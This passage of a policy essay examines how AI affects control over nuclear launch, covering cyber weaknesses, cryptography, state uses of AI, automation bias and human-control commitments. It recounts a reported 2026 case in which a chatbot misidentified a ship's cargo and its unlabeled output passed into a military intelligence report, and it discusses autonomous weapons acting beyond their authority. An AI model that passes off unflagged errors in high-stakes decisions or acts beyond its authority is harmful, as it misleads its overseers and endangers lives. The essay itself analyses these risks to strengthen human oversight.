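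Modernization will remove some of this protection, because the United States and Russia are both replacing old command systems with digital ones. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2018 that testers "routinely found mission-critical cyber vulnerabilities" in weapons under development. The tests were limited, and officials sometimes dismissed the results as unrealistic. The finding was about American weapons in general, so it does not show that the new nuclear command systems have such flaws, but it is a reason not to assume they are free of them.

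Old systems that don't work together have an accidental advantage, because an attacker needs a different method for each. If modernization moves every crew to the same digital platform, a shared flaw could become more likely even as each component becomes more secure. But engineers can monitor and repair modern software more easily.

Experts disagree about what to do. Avin and Amadae would keep autonomy and machine learning out of nuclear command and use purpose-built systems from trusted suppliers. Shaw and colleagues conclude that modernization should emphasize innovation over replacing Cold War designs. For example, they suggest that the United States use large constellations of small satellites, such as Starlink, which are harder to destroy than a few big ones. That is a good argument about ensuring that weapons always work when properly ordered. For preventing unauthorized launch, Avin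 and Amadae have the better case, since every new connection is a possible way in and a big commercial supplier would be one more thing that all crews share.

### AI in attack and defense

In 2019 Avin and Amadae expected AI mainly to make familiar attacks easier, for instance by speeding up the search for software flaws. They thought this could be enough to turn an "effectively secure" system into an insecure one. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to its model Claude Mythos Preview because it was much better at hacking than earlier models.

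AI could also help defenders. Avin and Amadae recommend formal verification for NC3, which means proving mathematically that software has certain properties. This has traditionally been extremely slow. Verifying the seL4 operating system kernel, for example, took 20 person-years. If AI can take over much of the work, such proofs could make shared flaws rarer, though they would not stop an insider or a thief who has the right codes.

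### If the cryptography fails

Avin and Amadae considered cryptography one of the few areas where defenders could make an attack require an astronomical amount of computing power. That protection lasts only as long as the algorithm remains unbroken. A large enough quantum computer, for example, could break the public-key cryptography that most of the internet has relied on.

The US National Security Agency requires the most sensitive American networks to move to post-quantum standards, which are meant to withstand attacks by quantum computers. Those networks presumably include some that serve nuclear forces.

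Public-key cryptography lets people communicate securely or check a digital signature without first sharing a secret. Launch crews compare the codes in an order with codes already in their safe. Breaking a public-key algorithm would not reveal those codes, but it might let an intruder forge the signature on a software update. If the same update went to every launch center, it could give them all the same flaw, and requiring extra votes would do almost nothing to contain it.

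## Does AI weaken human control over nuclear launch?

AI can weaken human control over a nuclear launch even if no state ever lets a machine launch a weapon. A leader might give a valid order based on misleading software output, or approve a recommendation they had no time to check. Neither would be unauthorized use. AI would plainly cause unauthorized use only if a system acted beyond its authority, and there is little public evidence that any state has built such a system.

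### Where states use AI

*AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems* (Saalman 2026), a survey for SIPRI, covers three of the nine nuclear-armed states. It uses official documents where they existed and technical, media and industry reports where they did not. The table shows the reported uses of AI that come closest to nuclear command, control and communications (NC3).

| Country | Closest reported use | Strength of the evidence |
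|---|---|---|
| United States | Diagnostics for NC3 communications equipment; AI to speed up human decisions | Official statements of intent, but Saalman writes only that AI "may have been" or is being integrated |
| China | Decision making and situational awareness in radars and early-warning platforms | Mostly secondary reports; the government publishes little about its NC3 |
| India | Production of nuclear-capable missiles | "Indications" only |

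In March 2025 General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, told Congress that the command would use AI to "enable and accelerate human decision-making". He spoke of opportunities to bring AI into the nuclear systems architecture, which suggests that much of this had not yet happened. CBS News' *How the military is using AI in war* mentions an internal Pentagon memo suggesting that the military used Anthropic's AI in areas that included nuclear weapons. That could mean anything from warhead research to launch procedures, so the memo is poor evidence of AI in NC3. Indian officials say almost nothing on the subject, and a 2022 report on military AI from India's Department of Defence Production does not contain the word "nuclear".

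None of the uses in Saalman's summary gives a machine the authority to launch. This is only mildly reassuring, because the systems are secret and the survey leaves out Russia and five other nuclear-armed states.

### A system that exceeds its authority

If software launched a missile without an order, that would be unauthorized use, though Wan might class a pure malfunction as accidental. In the American system, the software would need an unlock code and enough votes from launch centers. Somebody would have to have connected it to the launch equipment and either given it the codes or left them where it could access them.

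Weapons that steer themselves are a more immediate concern. SIPRI points to Russia's Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone that will reportedly operate autonomously once deployed. If a president ordered its release and it then struck a target nobody had chosen, the detonation would arguably be unauthorized even though the launch was authorized. Locks and launch codes could not prevent this, because the crew would already have used them to release the drone.

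A state could also automate retaliation deliberately to strengthen deterrence. An enemy may doubt that a leader would retaliate, or may hope to kill the leader first, but automated retaliation would not depend on the leader's resolve or survival. Because such a launch would be pre-delegated, one triggered by faulty sensors would be mistaken but not clearly unauthorized. Automation strengthens the threat only to the extent that nobody can stop the launch, even after a false alarm. Russia's Perimetr, as Lewis and Tertrais describe it, still leaves the last step to officers on duty.

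### A valid order based on false information

The best recent example of AI misleading a military did not involve nuclear launch. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, CNN, September 18, 2026) describes a report that circulated across the US military that spring, during the war with Iran. According to the report, a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons program.

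*AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) recounts CNN's account of how this happened. An analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report. Military aircraft were already in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board when officials looked more closely at the underlying intelligence and stopped the operation.

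CNN relied on four unnamed people, and the Pentagon did not respond to its questions. One of the four said the episode "almost started a war", which is a guess about how China would have reacted. Accounts of the CNN story disagree about who caught the error. Schuler credits officials who went back to the evidence, whereas The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* credits a Special Operations analyst. Schuler's version makes more sense, because both accounts say the analyst had used the chatbot. The difference matters because an outside check worked in Schuler's version, while in the Post's the analyst happened to notice his own mistake. Within days, three US senators demanded investigations of reported AI failures in military and intelligence operations, according to IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026).

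Several people were "in the loop" here. An analyst asked the question and sent out the report, and others read it and planned the boarding. But the report was in a familiar format, and apparently nothing in it showed later readers that its central claim came from a chatbot. Adding more readers would not have helped much if they all relied on the same unmarked source. This is a common-cause failure, like the shared software flaw that defeats a two-vote rule. The officials who finally checked also had time because a cargo ship is slow, whereas a president facing a missile warning would have only minutes.

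In 1983, the Soviet satellite system showed five incoming American missiles, and Stanislav Petrov had very little time to judge whether the warning was real. By his own later account, he reasoned that a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles. He also knew that the system was new and that ground radar had not confirmed the attack. He correctly reported a false alarm to his superiors. Investigators later attributed the warning to sunlight reflected off clouds.

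Petrov had no authority to launch anything, but he kept a false warning from reaching people who did. He could do this because he knew things that the satellite system did not take into account. He also knew that he was dealing with a computer's output, which the readers of the ship report apparently did not. Still, policymakers should be careful about relying on his example. He is famous because he was right, and an officer who used the same reasoning to dismiss a real but small attack would have caused a disastrous failure of positive control.

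### Why people stop checking

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. Even a diligent officer can develop it, because checking a system that has been right a thousand times feels like a waste of effort, and he has to explain himself more if he overrules the system than if he agrees with it.

Defense One (2026) describes two recent studies of people using chatbots. Researchers at Wharton found that users spent less and less time scrutinizing the results and relied on the AI's judgment even when they knew it was wrong, which the researchers call "cognitive surrender". A Princeton paper found that a chatbot's flattery gives people false confidence. Neither study was about trained officers watching a warning display, who may well be more suspicious than the average chatbot user. But SIPRI points out that operators lose skills they no longer practice,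 a related problem that training can't easily prevent. Defense One also quotes a warning that AI can discourage experienced analysts from following gut feelings that pick out rare exceptions, and Petrov's false alarm was one such exception.

Opaque outputs make checking harder even for someone who wants to do it. An officer who doubts a satellite can look at the radar. But if software merges the satellite, the radar and a dozen other feeds into one assessment, he may not know which of them produced the alarm or whether any of them disagreed. SIPRI warns that an opaque recommendation can bias a decision-maker towards acting, but Lu Chuanying, a Chinese scholar whom Saalman cites, expects opacity to make people doubt the system in an emergency. Misplaced trust makes a launch on a false alarm more likely, and leaders who wrongly doubt the system may ignore a real attack.

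### A decision in name only

The person who decides might have no way to check, unlike the people in the ship episode, who could check but nearly failed to. For example, software could assess a warning, pick a response and present it to a president with two minutes left to decide. If the president says yes, the order is valid, so no safeguard against unauthorized use would stop it.

A reasonable test of whether the president really made the decision is whether they would have rejected a wrong recommendation. If they would have approved it anyway, their approval gave the launch legal authority but did not control it. By this test, the decision can be nominal even if the software is entirely accurate. The test also applies without AI, since a president with a few minutes and a short list of strike options already depends heavily on what officers present. AI would make this problem worse by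 adding a recommendation that the officers themselves might be unable to explain.

AI outside the nuclear forces can also shorten the time leaders have to decide, and this is SIPRI's main concern. American early-warning satellites, for example, detect both nuclear and conventional attacks. If a rival used AI to mount a sophisticated cyberattack on a space system that serves both purposes, the United States might respond as if its nuclear deterrent were under attack. Saalman describes a similar fear in a 2018 report from Tsinghua University: AI could help the United States track the mobile launchers that carry Chinese and Russian missiles, and leaders who expect to lose their missiles feel pressure to launch first. A government that keeps AI out of its own NC3 could therefore still have less time to decide because of its rival's conventional capabilities.

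### Could AI make warning safer?

There is a good case that AI could help leaders avoid misjudgment. The same Tsinghua report argues that when nuclear-armed states distrust each other, better reconnaissance gives their leaders more credible information. Zhang Dongdong of Dalian Maritime University, whom Saalman also cites, argued in 2022 that AI could reduce misjudgment by making early warning more reliable. AI might also give leaders more time to question a warning. If software cut the time needed to assess it from three minutes to one, the president would gain two minutes.

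Whether fewer false alarms mean less danger depends on how people react to the ones that remain. Suppose that a warning system produces one serious false alarm per decade, and that officers and leaders mistake 1% of these for real attacks. The chance of a real attack is 0.001 per year, and a real attack always sets off the alarm. Suppose that a new system then replaces this one and produces a tenth as many false alarms.

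| System | False alarms per year | Share wrongly accepted | Accepted false alarms per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 0.1 | 1% | 0.001 |
| New, equally skeptical staff | 0.01 | 1% | 0.0001 |
| New, more trusting staff | 0.01 | 10% | 0.001 |
| New, staff who never overrule it | 0.01 | 100% | 0.01 |

If people stay as skeptical as before, the new system is ten times safer. If they become ten times more trusting, the whole gain disappears, and if they stop overruling it, the new system is ten times more dangerous than the old one. Some extra trust is justified, because the chance that any given alarm is real rises from about 1% (0.001 divided by 0.101) to about 9% (0.001 divided by 0.011). But ten out of eleven alarms would still be false, so an officer would be wrong to assume that an alarm is probably real because the system rarely raises one.

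These numbers are made up, and nobody has good real ones. Developers have no recordings of a large missile attack, so they have to train and test on simulations. The dangerous errors are likely to come from situations that no one thought to simulate. The promised extra minutes are also uncertain, since Cotton's stated aim was to accelerate decisions, and commanders could use faster assessment to demand faster ones.

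I expect AI to help most where it only raises doubts about a warning, for instance by flagging that two sensors disagree, and people still have to confirm an attack from the raw data. Even then, a mistaken doubt could delay a response to a real attack.

### What states have promised

According to SIPRI, just over half of the nuclear-armed states have said explicitly that they intend to keep human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, but they have not agreed on what human control means.

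In the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States committed to keeping a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to start or end nuclear use. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping jointly affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement is narrower because it covers the decision but not the information that leads to it. Saalman adds that China's definition of human control remains unclear, and that a Chinese white paper of November 2025 returned to calling for human control over "relevant weapons systems" without singling out nuclear ones. The United States published no new posture review in 2025, but Cotton repeated the 2022 wording to Congress that March.

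American officials describe human control differently for conventional and nuclear weapons. For conventional weapons, the Pentagon requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" and avoids the term "loop." Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official who helped draft that policy, argues that the term falsely implies that a human oversees a weapon continuously until impact. For nuclear weapons, officials do speak of human control and of a human in the loop. Saalman notes that this double standard could cause trouble for platforms that carry both kinds of weapon.

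The joint statement helps guard against a machine having launch authority, and on a natural reading it rules out fully automated retaliation. It does not address cases where a leader is misled or makes the decision in name only, because a human still decides in both. The American wording also covers the stage of informing the decision, but in the ship episode people took part at every stage and the error still happened. To prevent that kind of error, a commitment would have to specify what information the person must be able to see and how long they must have to examine it.

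Wider agreements have the same gap, and some important states have not joined them. In 2024, 63 countries endorsed a "Blueprint for Action" on military AI that emphasizes human control over nuclear use, but China and India did not. The UN General Assembly addressed AI in nuclear command systems in resolution 80/23 of December 2025, but its resolutions are recommendations that the nuclear-armed states can disregard.

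### More time and better checks

Some other proposals would do more to help the person who must decide whether to launch. UNIDIR's *Nuclear Risk Reduction: An Illustrative Compendium* (Opatowski, 2026) draws on more than 100 official documents to collect measures that governments proposed between 2015 and 2024, without judging their merits. It lists reliable command and control among operational measures and AI under the governance of technology, which is a reasonable split for a catalog. In practice the two belong together, because the harm AI can do depends largely on how much time the command system allows for catching errors.

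Among operational measures, the five recognized nuclear-weapon states most often mention de-targeting, which means not keeping missiles aimed at another country. States without nuclear weapons more often raise the security of command systems and de-alerting, which means making missiles unable to launch at short notice. De-targeting would give a leader no extra time to question a warning, and crews can reverse it quickly. De-alerting could give a leader hours, but it weakens positive control because an enemy might destroy the missiles before crews could ready them. Two rivals might also race to restore their forces in a crisis. The always/never dilemma explains why the states that own the weapons favor de-targeting, even though it does less to prevent hurried decisions.

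A fail-safe review is a comprehensive, independent review of a state's safeguards against accidental, inadvertent or unauthorized nuclear use. NTI wants nuclear-armed states to conduct such reviews and to include AI in them. This seems to me the most promising remedy, because reviewers can examine what a promise of human control leaves out. They could trace whether a chatbot's claim is still labeled as AI-generated when it reaches a commander. Schuler relays CNN's finding that American military and intelligence agencies have no single standard for verifying AI-generated information, so verification is an obvious place to start. Reviewers could also plant false warnings in exercises and count how many the officers catch, which would replace the invented acceptance rates in the table above with measured ones.

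A state can do all of this alone, without a treaty or revealing weaknesses in its controls to a rival. But that also means other states would have to take its word that the review was independent and that anyone acted on the results.
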